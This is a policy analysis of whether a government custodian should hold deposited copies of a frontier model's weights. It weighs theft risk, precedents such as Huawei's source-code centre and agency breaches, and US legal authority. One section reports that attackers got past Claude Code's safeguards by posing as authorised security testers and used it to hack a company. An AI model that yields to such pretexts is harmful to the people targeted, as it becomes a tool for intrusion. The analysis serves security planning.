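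Harris's predictions are closer to what someone might do with a held copy. An employee with access to a running copy of Heron could try thousands of prompts, find a few that get past its refusals, and use them on the public service or sell them. The failed attempts would happen on the regulator's machine, so the developer would see only the prompts that worked. Split keys would not prevent this if the employee were allowed to take part in a retest. A second person would have to compare the logged prompts with the tests in the signed order.

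### Huawei's source code in Britain

Nevada's problem was a dishonest inspector. In Britain, vetted, capable inspectors held a company's source code for years and still could not show that the equipment in use ran software built from that code.

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. The British government and Huawei had agreed to set it up to manage the risks of using the Chinese company's equipment in British telephone and broadband networks. Huawei owned the centre, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government body, led the technical oversight and was supposed to decide alone which products the centre examined. The head of the NCSC chaired an oversight board created in 2014, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year.

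The centre's security rules were strict. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) records that all staff needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services must have. New recruits worked under escort while they waited for it, typically for six months. One recruit failed the vetting in 2018 and had to leave. That year the centre moved to a new building, which government security teams assessed and Huawei's own teams approved to hold all of the company's source code. The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018.

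A custodian of AI weights could copy this arrangement, in which the owner approves the building and the government vets the staff. The rules made hiring difficult, because few people had both the technical skills and the background to pass vetting. They also prevented staff from taking their most sensitive work home during the pandemic.

The centre was supposed to compile Huawei's source code and compare the result with the binary that British operators were using. The HCSEC Oversight Board called this goal binary equivalence. The two files could differ, as long as anyone examining them could explain the differences. The board's 2018 report described a trial with four products from different parts of Huawei's range. After great effort, Huawei and the centre had built one of the four repeatedly from source. The board expected them to do the same for the other three in the first half of 2018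 and for all remaining products by mid-2020. Until then, it could offer only "limited assurance" about Huawei's equipment.

A year later, the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that no British operator had been able to use even the successful version, which was for a piece of broadband equipment, because it depended on versions of other components that their networks lacked. Huawei had delivered binaries for the other three products, but the centre had not finished checking any. The board could not be confident that the source code the centre examined was "precisely that used to build the binaries running in the UK networks".

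The trouble came from how Huawei built its software. To get the same binary twice, engineers need the same source code, compiler and settings each time. The centre found virtual machines that still contained code from earlier builds, and compilers that could give different results from the same input. Some components with the same version number differed significantly. Huawei's development teams also managed source code in different ways. The centre therefore could not easily tell whether a mismatch between two binaries was an accident of the build or a sign that someone had changed the code.

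The NCSC's predecessor had already demanded proper records of code, tools and settings in 2010. In 2016 the centre described many of these faults in a report, but Huawei rejected the findings. The two sides then worked together for years more before establishing that the faults affected all of the company's product lines. Heron's regulator should therefore try to reproduce the served files from the deposit before granting approval, while the developer still has a strong reason to fix any problems.

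The source code was useful even without proof that it matched. The centre completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering, not to interference by the Chinese state. Once operators knew about the defects, they could partly guard against them. A regulator could likewise learn something about Heron's weaknesses from a copy that differed slightly from the public version, though it couldn't use those findings to prove that the developer had broken a rule.

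The board also warned that proof of a match would not show whether the software was secure or well made. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) shows that during 2020 Huawei provided eight product builds that the centre could link to its source code. The company also promised binary equivalence for the official releases of all the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020. But the report found no overall improvement in the quality and security of Huawei's software that year.

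The centre's independence depended on hardware deliveries, the director's authority and contract terms, which had little to do with source code. Ernst & Young found that in 2020 Huawei was late in delivering the hardware for six of nine requests, and that the letter giving the centre's director authority over money and staff had expired before it was replaced. The board did not think either lapse had affected the centre's work. It was more concerned that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to examine. Developers could delay a weights deposit in the same ways, for instance by being slow to supply the chips needed to run the model.

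American trade sanctions on Huawei then reduced the centre's productivity, and in November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a separate company that was not on the sanctions list. The NCSC had already advised operators to stop buying some Huawei products, because the sanctions would make it harder to provide enough assurance about them. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) announced that ministers had ordered 35 operators to remove Huawei equipment from public 5G networks by the end of 2027.

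The public reports stopped as well. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* described a gap that began in 2021, although the centre in Banbury was still working. The government later replaced the oversight board with "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. Without the reports, outsiders can't tell whether Huawei kept its promise on binary equivalence. A law that creates a weights custodian should require it to publish regular reports, so that a minister cannot quietly end them.

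### How weights differ from source code

Checking deployed weights against a deposited copy should be easier than checking Huawei's binaries against their source code, because weights don't have to be compiled. If the developer serves the same file it deposited, comparing hashes is enough. Matching becomes harder, though less so than with Huawei, if the developer converts the weights before serving them, by rounding the numbers or rearranging them for a particular chip. The custodian would then need either the converted file or the exact program and settings that produced it. The inference code does have to be compiled, and a custodian could use the trusted build procedure for that part of the deposit.

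A regulator could not do a trusted build of model weights, as a voting-system laboratory does when it compiles reviewed source code itself so that it knows where the binary came from. Compiling takes an afternoon or so, but the equivalent for weights would be to repeat the expensive training run, which would be very unlikely to produce the same numbers. The regulator therefore has to accept the finished weights from the developer and rely on tests of what they do.

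A regulator also can't inspect weights the way the Banbury team inspected source code. A skilled reader can find a missing security check in a few lines of code, but a model's weights are trillions of numbers with no equivalent line to find. Researchers can learn some things from a model's internal signals, but they usually have to run the model to do so, whereas a source code custodian can do much of its work by reading the code.

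Stolen weights are also easier to use than stolen source code. A thief with a voting system's source code could search it for flaws, but would still need access to the machines to change an election. A rival with Huawei's source code would need to compile it and make the equipment it runs on. Someone who stole the full Heron deposit would have the weights, the inference code and instructions for running them, and could run the model on rented chips. The checks that escrow agents recommend increase this risk, because a more complete deposit is more useful to both the custodian and a thief. Existing schemes therefore offer little evidence that their security would be good enough for frontier weights.

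AI models also change faster than voting systems or telecoms equipment. The voting system in Scott County had been certified for more than three years when federal staff checked it, and the EAC's rules allow a test campaign to run for 18 months before the laboratory has to send the system back. The NCSC wanted the Banbury centre to evaluate each relevant Huawei product at least once every two years. OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o and withdrew it within four days. A regulator that took months to prepare each reference copy would hold models that the public no longer used.

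The voting and Huawei schemes also had the advantage that inspectors could examine the software in use without going to the manufacturer, because a county owns its voting machines and a telephone company controls its network. Heron runs on computers that its developer owns or rents, so the regulator would need the developer's cooperation or a legal right to enter its data centres to compare files as the EAC does.

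## The risk of theft from a government custodian

A deposit gives thieves a second place to steal Heron's weights from. The developer must keep its own copy to serve the public, so even a very secure custodian adds to the total risk of theft. How much it adds depends mainly on how well the custodian guards its copy and on how many governments demand one.

### How a second copy changes the odds

Suppose that in any year there is a 2% chance that someone steals the weights from the developer and a 3% chance that someone steals them from the custodian. These figures are illustrative, since there are no confirmed thefts of closed frontier models from which to calculate real ones. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − (0.98 × 0.97), or about 4.9%. Over five years the chance rises to 22%, compared with 9.6% for the developer alone.

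A regulator that takes every new version always has a recent one, so it faces the full yearly risk of theft every year. The five-year figure would exaggerate the danger if the regulator took only one deposit, because a thief would gain little from a five-year-old model.

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the developer's risk at 2%.

| Arrangement | Custodian's yearly risk | Total yearly risk | Total over five years |
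|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | None | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| One custodian | 3% | 4.9% | 22% |
| One custodian that shares a supplier with the developer | 3% | 4.0% | 18% |
| One custodian that is safer than the developer | 1% | 3.0% | 14% |
| One custodian that keeps its copy offline | 0.3% | 2.3% | 11% |
| Four custodians | 3% each | 13% | 51% |

The calculation for a shared supplier assumes that one percentage point of each party's risk comes from a flaw in software that both use. That flaw would expose both copies, so the total counts it only once. Sharing a supplier does not make either party safer, and it could raise both risks because a supplier that served both would be a better target. A breach at the custodian might also help an attacker reach the developer, if the custodian's files describe the developer's defences. If this raised the developer's risk to 2.5%, the total with one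 ordinary custodian would be 5.4%.

Even if a custodian is half as likely as the developer to have the weights stolen, adding one raises the total risk of theft from 2% to 3%. The total could fall only if the scheme also required the developer to improve its security, and a government could require that without holding a copy.

Keeping the copy offline reduces the risk most. The table is based on the assumption that officials decrypt the weights for two weeks a year. If the original 3% risk were spread evenly over the year, those two weeks would account for about 0.1%. The rest of the 0.3% allows for someone stealing both the drive and enough shares of the key. This reasoning fails if an intruder is already inside the custodian's network and can wait until the weights are next decrypted, so the machine that runs the retests must stay off the network as well.

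One custodian would probably hold models from several developers. A single break-in could then expose all of them, which would give attackers reason to spend much more on the attempt. A separate key for each deposit would limit the damage, provided that officials never opened several deposits at once.

### RAND's five security levels

The risk of theft depends on who wants the weights. RAND's 2024 report defined five security levels by which attackers a system could probably stop.

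| Level | Attackers | Rough limit of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Several days and $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks and $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months and $1 million |
| 4 | Leading cyber institutions, mostly those of states, in standard operations | 100 people, a year and $10 million |
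| 5 | The most capable of those institutions, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion |

The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, noted that developers do not publish the security levels they have reached, then offered a personal estimate. The speaker also said that some developers still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this was becoming less common. Such developers already have several copies to protect, even without giving one to a regulator.

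There is little sign that anyone has reached level 5, the top security level. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, a co-author of RAND's report, proposed a national effort to get there. Nevo warned that AI models would also strengthen attackers with fewer resources than a state. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared only in 2026. It calls for rules written specifically for AI data centres, which would let developers stay productive and update their systems.

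A custodian's copy is easier to protect than the developer's. Heron's developer has to keep the weights on many connected machines that serve the public around the clock, while its researchers keep changing them. The custodian can store its copy offline for months and accept security rules that would make ordinary development impossible. It could therefore reach a higher one of RAND's security levels than the developer for much less money. But there appears to be no public rating of any regulator or testing institute against those levels, so the best available evidence is how agencies have protected other companies' secrets.

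### Four breaches at government agencies

The four cases here are known because something went wrong, so they cannot be used to calculate how often agencies lose data, but they give details of how intruders got in and how long they stayed.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) receives companies' financial filings through its online system, EDGAR. In 2016 a hacker got past EDGAR's login controls and took earnings results before companies had published them. Clayton (2018), in *Testimony on “Oversight of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission”*, traced the intrusion to a defect in EDGAR and said it exposed test filings, which companies can submit in advance to check that their documents will load. Companies did not have to put real results in these tests, but some did. The SEC (2019) alleged that the hacker, Oleksandr Ieremenko, passed the files to traders, who made at least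 $4.1 million by trading shares before at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October 2016.

Clayton, then the SEC's chairman, learned of the intrusion in August 2017, ten months after the last of those trades. He told Congress that the agency had been slow to recognise the break-in and its seriousness because of technical and organisational weaknesses. A system that one hacker could steal from for months probably did not meet level 3 by RAND's definitions. The companies that sent real results had also given the SEC secrets it did not need, and Heron's developer would do the same if it deposited a version without safeguards.

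Hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in 2020, while it was assessing the first COVID-19 vaccines. According to DutchNews.nl's *EMA hack was a targeted attack by foreign power, NOS source claims* (2020), the agency discovered them after an employee appeared to be logging in at unusual times. The hackers were using that employee's account and had bypassed its two-step verification.

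Accounts differ on how long the hackers had access to the European drug regulator's systems. The agency's head said two weeks, according to SecurityWeek's *Cyberattack ‘Won’t Affect Vaccine Delivery Timeline’*. Gizmodo's *Chinese and Russian Hackers Reportedly Stole Vaccine Data from European Drug Regulator* (2021) cited a Dutch newspaper's report that Russian hackers had been inside for more than a month. The newspaper's sources also described an earlier attack by China-backed hackers, who got in through a German university.

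The EMA found that the breach affected only one computer application, but that the intruders had read other organisations' documents, including papers on the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines. Some of the material soon appeared online, and the EMA warned that the hackers had manipulated some emails in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. On closer examination, it found that the individual emails were genuine, but that the hackers had combined extracts from different people's mailboxes and added their own titles. The breach did not delay vaccine approvals. A thief who took Heron could similarly alter it and publish the result as "the approved model". The regulator could expose the forgery by comparing it with the signed manifest, but many people who downloaded it would never check.

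A breach at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had a better outcome. CISA kept chemical plants' security plans in an online system called the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. In January 2024 an attacker got in through a remote-access device made by the software company Ivanti, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Notification of Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Cybersecurity Intrusion*. The attacker had access from 23 to 26 January, when CISA noticed suspicious activity and immediately took the system offline (CISA, 2024).

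In a letter to companies that June, CISA reported no evidence that data had left the system, but could not rule out that the attacker had viewed the plants' security plans and assessments of their weaknesses. It notified organisations representing more than 100,000 people, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The attacker may not have been able to read the files, though. CISA told The Record that it had encrypted all the data and that the attacker's kind of access did not include the keys. This is modest evidence for the split keys and separate storage that a weights custodian would use.

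CISA could have held less data. Congress had let the chemical security programme's legal authority expire in July 2023, but six months later the agency was still storing plans it could no longer legally demand. A law on reference copies should therefore state what happens to the copies if the programme ends, which S. 2938 does not do.

The longest of the four intrusions took place at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks. The intruder read employees' mailboxes through a service account (one meant for software instead of a person) that had administrator rights. Sagalow (2025), writing for S&P Global, dates the access from May 2023 to February 2025, about 21 months. Microsoft, which hosted the email, then noticed unusual activity and alerted the agency. The OCC confirmed the breach and disabled the account the following day (OCC, 2025).

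The intruder had access to an estimated 148,000 OCC emails, according to SIFMA's *Financial Groups Urge Administration to Address Pattern of Data Security Lapses*, a statement by several financial trade associations. Some contained highly sensitive information about banks' finances. In a draft letter to Congress quoted by Fortune (2025), the OCC said it expected "demonstrable harm to public confidence". Its acting head promised to fix what its public notice called "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". An intruder who spent 21 months inside a weights custodian's network could have waited for several openings of the deposit.

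However, emails are easier to steal than weights. Hundreds of people need their mailboxes every day, whereas a custodian can isolate weights in one place, as RAND points out in a later report. Weights are also much larger. Assuming 100 kilobytes per email, 148,000 emails would take up about 15 gigabytes, roughly a hundredth of Kimi K3's download. An attacker copying that download over a connection of 100 megabits a second would need about 35 hours. The CISA intruder had enough time for this, but if a custodian had to keep its machine online, it could cap outgoing data at one gigabyte a day, and copying the model would then take more than four years.

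A more recent incident shows the risk of governments sharing a supplier. In late January 2026, criminals stole employees' data from the European Commission and the Dutch government by breaking into software that manages staff mobile devices. ITdaily's *Hackers steal data of European Commission and Dutch government employees* names an Ivanti product in the Dutch case, and the Commission appears to have used the same one. Ivanti also made the device involved in the CISA breach. If several governments held copies of Heron on systems from one supplier, a thief who knew of a new flaw in those systems could target the least careful government.

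### Whether companies then shared less

After the OCC breach, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending the agency information electronically, according to *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025). Sagalow cites media reports that Bank of America also paused some sharing. Citigroup, which was under tighter supervision because of an earlier OCC order, kept sharing information as before.

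Besides their financial data, the banks were worried about the reports on their own cyber defences that they routinely sent the OCC. Two months after discovering the breach, the agency still had not told them whether the hackers had obtained any of these reports. Some banks learned how extensive the breach was from the press. David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, told Robertson and colleagues that the banks' response was "a fundamental breakdown of the examination authority". Carleton Goss, another former OCC lawyer, told Sagalow that the response wasn't crazy, because banks also owe confidentiality to other parties. OCC examiners could still see records on the banks' premises.

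Heron's developer might likewise refuse the next deposit and offer inspections at its own site instead. Under a voluntary scheme, nobody could stop it. Under S. 2938, a refusal would bring daily fines and block the release of its next model, so the developer would have to comply or go to court. There is no public sign that vaccine makers withheld data from the EMA, and they had good reason not to, because they needed its approval. A regulator therefore has the most influence before approval, and a breach would hurt its relationship with developers most when it wanted something from them after approval.

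The trade associations represent the firms that have to supply the data, so it is unsurprising that they wanted companies to keep control of it and agencies to collect only what they need. But the SEC had come to a similar view of some of its own data collection after the EDGAR breach. In December 2017 it postponed a new requirement for investment funds to file monthly reports on their holdings through EDGAR, and let large fund groups keep the information in their own records in the meantime.

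The SEC later made part of this permanent in its *Amendments to the Timing Requirements for Filing Reports on Form N-PORT* (2019). Funds had to prepare each month's data within 30 days and hand it over if asked, but did not have to file it until 60 days after the end of the quarter. By then the data would be less useful to a thief, and the report for the last month of each quarter could become public as soon as it was filed. The SEC also stopped collecting social security numbers on several forms.

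Clayton did not want to restrict the SEC's data much further. When senators questioned him about the breach, he defended the agency's plan to use a large new database of trades, which he expected to help it catch insider trading. He argued that it was no time to limit "our access to sensitive information", SC Magazine reported. His distinction between data the agency needs immediately and data that can wait would also be useful for weights. A regulator could reduce the harm from a theft by taking custody of Heron a year after its release, when freely available models might have caught up. Under that schedule, it would have no copy in May, when the journalist's story appeared.

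### What developers have lost

Developers have lost models too. Both leaks mentioned in RAND's 2024 report started with someone outside the company who had been trusted with a copy. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model appeared online in 2023 after Meta had given them to approved researchers. Mistral's chief executive blamed its 2024 leak on an employee of a customer that had early access. A locked government deposit should be much safer, because both companies had shared their models fairly freely, but these cases are the nearest thing to a record of what happens to copies held outside the developer.

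Otherwise, developers are known to have lost secrets about how they build models, but not closed frontier models themselves. In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds its models. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

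These cases fit a distinction that RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) makes between a model's weights, which a developer can lock up, and the techniques behind them, which are spread across code, messages and people's memories. An employee can give away some of those techniques in a short conversation. A complete deposit would also contain some of them, because the inference code and configuration files show how the developer built the model. A theft from the custodian could therefore help a rival design its next model as well as run the stolen one.

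Developers' security record looks better than the agencies', but it is less complete. US law required the OCC to tell Congress about its breach. OpenAI told its employees and board about the 2023 intrusion but not the public, which learned of it from the press more than a year later. Some thefts may also remain undiscovered. The absence of a known theft from a leading developer is encouraging, but it is too weak as evidence to show that a developer's yearly risk is 2% rather than, say, 5%.

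### AI and the cost of an attack

Attackers can now automate much of the work that once needed a skilled team. Earlier in 2026, a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both simulated attacks that the UK's AI Security Institute was then using, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, an article on the news site Yellow. It succeeded in six of ten attempts on a company network, which takes 32 steps to break, and three of ten on an industrial control system. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company network attack in three of ten attempts. At an illustrative $200 per attempt, the $10,000 budget that RAND gave a level 2 attacker would pay for 50 attempts.

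A simulated network can be easier to attack than a real one, for example if no defenders are watching it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that this newer OpenAI model could consistently exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The model also passed only 52% of its tests of evading detection, about the same as its predecessor. A custodian with good monitoring would therefore have a reasonable chance of catching an attack that used the model.

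But progress has been fast. The previous version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the company network in only three of ten attempts. When OpenAI assessed Astra, it could not rule out that the model met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

Criminals and spies cannot usually switch off a commercial model's safeguards. According to The Next Web's *EU officials were targeted on WhatsApp, an internal document shows*, attackers are limited mainly by the cost of running a model and the work of defeating its safeguards, not by the model's ability. One group got past the safeguards on Claude Code by posing as an engineer doing authorised security tests, then used it to move through a Taiwanese technology company's systems. A thief who stole a model that was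 good at hacking and removed its safeguards could use it to steal other models.

If easier attacks doubled the risk at both the developer and the custodian, the chance of at least one theft would rise from 4.9% to 9.8% a year. Defenders can use the same AI models to find and fix flaws first, so the increase may be smaller or temporary. An agency with old, custom-built systems would probably fix flaws more slowly than an AI company. A hacking model cannot reach a drive that isn't connected to a network, so offline storage becomes more valuable as online attacks get easier.

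### Could a classified facility keep the copy safe?

Supporters of a government copy can reply that states already guard secrets of similar value, including nuclear weapon designs. Los Alamos has run OpenAI's o3 on a classified network since 2025, with no publicly known theft. All four agencies lost control of internet-connected systems, which attackers entered through a web service, staff accounts or a remote-access device. A classified network with no outside connection would have blocked those routes.

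The experience of Belgium's state security service partly supports this reply. Roussi (2025), in *Chinese hackers siphoned off Belgian state security emails, report says*, reports in Politico that hackers took about a tenth of the service's incoming and outgoing emails between 2021 and 2023. They broke into an external mail server that did not carry classified information. Even an intelligence agency failed to protect its connected systems for about two years, but separating them from its classified systems worked.

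Isolation did not stop Joshua Schulte, a software engineer at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), from taking a large collection of the agency's hacking tools from an internal network in 2016. WikiLeaks began publishing the collection the following year. The CIA could not determine how much he had taken, and its review put the amount at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper figure is more than 20 times the size of Kimi K3's download. According to the review, the agency might never have discovered the theft if he had secretly given the files to a foreign state instead of publishing them. Split keys and a supervised room would make such a theft harder, but only if staff follow the rules every time the stored weights are opened.

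Weights are also easier to use than many of the secrets in classified facilities. A country that steals a nuclear weapon design still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and factories to shape it. Someone who steals Heron's weights needs only enough chips to run the model. A facility that is secure enough to hold weapon designs might therefore not be secure enough to hold weights.

Suppose lawmakers decided that a government copy should add no more than one percentage point to the five-year risk of theft, raising it from 9.6% to 10.6%. The custodian's yearly risk would have to stay below about 0.22%, or one theft in roughly 450 years. No facility could demonstrate this from its record alone, because it would need about 1,360 years without a theft to show with 95% confidence that its risk was below that limit. Lawmakers would have to judge the custodian by its design and by whether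 independent teams had tried and failed to steal a dummy deposit.

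## Power under United States law to demand and keep copies

No federal statute expressly lets a regulator demand a developer's weights and keep them. If a regulator tried, the developer could contest whether the government may demand a copy, whether it must pay for the copy, and what it may do with the copy. These questions are separate, so an agency could have clear authority to demand Heron's weights and still owe the developer money, or it could owe nothing and be free to pass the weights to the military.

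### The Defense Production Act

A president cannot order a deposit of model weights without authority from Congress. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to head off a strike, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he needed such authority, even during the Korean War. The law that comes closest to providing it for AI is the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA), which lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

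Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information from anyone when this is "necessary or appropriate" to administer or enforce the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The power also covers inspections of a company's records and property. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make AI companies report on their training, safety tests and weights, according to Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026). Companies had to report who held the weights and how they were protected, but did not have to hand over the files. The order is no longer in force.

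The government could argue that a weights file is information and that copying it is a thorough form of inspection. The Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so officials might justify a demand for Heron's weights to test whether attackers could use the model against the power grid. Keeping a reference copy for years to check whether the public is getting the approved model would be harder to justify, because it has little to do with defence production. The maximum fine for refusing is $10,000, a weak penalty for a large company, though an individual could also go to prison for up to a year.

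Title I of the Defense Production Act is stronger. It lets the president require a company to accept a government contract and fill it before other customers' orders. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Agencies often use the Act to get their orders filled first, but Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that they had barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

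The government could try to use Title I to buy a copy of Heron under a compulsory contract. However, a federal regulation lets companies reject such orders for items they do not supply, unless the Commerce Department overrides this default. Developers of closed models could invoke this rule because they usually sell access, not weights. OpenAI would have more trouble arguing that it does not supply weights, because it has already put o3's weights on a government computer.

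The Congressional Research Service says the president must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. Weights are hardly scarce in the usual sense, since their owner can copy them in hours. The government might reply that the statute applies this condition to controls on civilian distribution, and that taking one copy does not control anyone's access to Heron.

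Title II of the original Act let the president requisition property. Congress allowed that title to expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A court would probably hesitate to find the same power in the titles that Congress kept. Under the major questions doctrine, courts are also sceptical when officials claim vast powers from ambiguous wording. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recently used this doctrine against the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs.

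Most of the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap funding law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved the date to 11 December. The Senate passed the stopgap by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that Congress had not passed another stopgap by 30 November.

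The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not list either of these powers among the four sections of the Act that never expire. But the information-gathering section itself gives the president that power for two years after the Act lapses. A developer that received a demand during a lapse could dispute which provision controls.

H.R. 7688, a House bill, would renew the Act until September 2031. It would raise the fine for withholding information to $100,000 and limit Title I's priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April, but it had no Senate companion in August. If it passed, Title I would be even harder to use for a routine deposit. Congress has lately renewed the Act for a few months at a time, so a custodian that planned to keep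 Heron for five years would be unwise to rely on it either way.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

These powers have come closest to being tested in a dispute that began over contract terms. The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024, under a contract with Anthropic that barred its use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to use the Defense Production Act unless the company accepted the terms by that Friday.

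According to Rozenshtein, the Pentagon might either demand the existing model without the contract's restrictions or order Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove restrictions built into the model. He thought the government had a better case for the first demand because it could argue that the product stayed the same and only the terms changed. A retrained model would look more like a new product, which the DPA does not clearly let the government order. He compared retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge refused one of those requests, though under a different and weaker law.

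There is no public sign that the Pentagon asked for a copy of Claude's weights, but the same distinction would matter if it did. The weights already exist, so a developer couldn't complain, as Apple did, that the government was forcing it to create something. It could still argue that it sells a service and has never sold a copy of the weights.

The Pentagon apparently dropped the threat by the end of the week (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*). On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. Endrias and Rozenshtein pointed out that the government treated Claude as too dangerous to keep only days after treating it as indispensable. They knew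 of only one earlier public use of the designation powers, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two procurement laws. Hegseth made a determination under one of them, section 4713 of title 41, on 3 March (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend it. In the other case, a California judge ruled in August that the Pentagon had acted illegally. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported that the judge found "unlawful retaliation" and no meaningful threat to national security. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called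 the government's supporting record "slim".

The Washington court then ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

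No court has decided whether the DPA applies to an AI model, let alone its weights. Katsas's reasoning suggests why a military customer might want its own copy, which the developer could not alter. The California ruling also gives developers a possible defence if an agency has the power to demand weights but uses it to punish a company for its opinions.

The threat may also have helped the Pentagon without a court ruling. Rozenshtein expected that a company facing a formal DPA order would comply under protest, to avoid criminal penalties, and immediately ask a court to block the order. This makes sense for most products but is a poor remedy for weights, because a judge who later ruled for the developer could not be sure that officials had deleted every copy.

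### Subpoenas, inspections and Regulation AT

An agency that already suspects a developer of breaking the law can take the easier route of issuing a subpoena. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), courts will generally enforce a subpoena if the investigation is within the agency's authority, the demand is reasonably specific, and the material is relevant. After the journalist's story in May, for example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might investigate whether Heron's developer had deceived its customers and demand the weights as evidence, but it could get the March version only if the developer still had it.

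The FTC's governing statute requires a custodian to take charge of material that the agency obtains by compulsion, and to return it on request when the investigation ends. But Congress wrote these rules with documents in mind, and they let the agency keep copies it has made, which would defeat the purpose of returning model weights.

Subpoenas suit investigations better than routine deposits, because the recipient can object in court before handing anything over. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that let police inspect hotels' guest records on demand. It held that the city could not punish hotel owners for refusing unless they first had a chance to take their objections to a neutral decision-maker.

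The Court allows more warrantless inspection of closely regulated industries, but in *Patel* it counted only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. AI developers would probably not qualify while they can release most models without federal permission. Even for a junkyard, under *New York v. Burger* (1987), the law must limit when inspectors may come and what they may examine. A statute that let officials demand any weights at any time would therefore be hard to defend under this exception. These cases also concern officials who look at records and leave, whereas a custodian would keep a working copy of the company's main product.

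The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American derivatives markets, met similar objections when it proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT) in 2015. The rule would have required certain algorithmic trading firms to keep their source code in a repository and open it to CFTC or Justice Department officials on request, without a subpoena. The firms regarded the code as their most valuable secret. J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a CFTC commissioner, argued that the rule would deny firms the chance to challenge a demand before complying.

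In 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise under which its staff would need either a subpoena or a "special call", a demand approved by a vote of the commissioners. Critics objected that a special call still did not go through a court. The agency withdrew the whole proposal in 2020 and turned to broader principles for managing the risks of electronic trading.

The failure of Regulation AT suggests that companies would strongly resist a weights deposit. A deposit would be more intrusive, because under the CFTC's plan firms would have kept the repositories themselves and officials would have read the code when they needed it. No court ruled on Regulation AT, so its failure does not prove that the rule was unlawful.

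### When the government would have to pay

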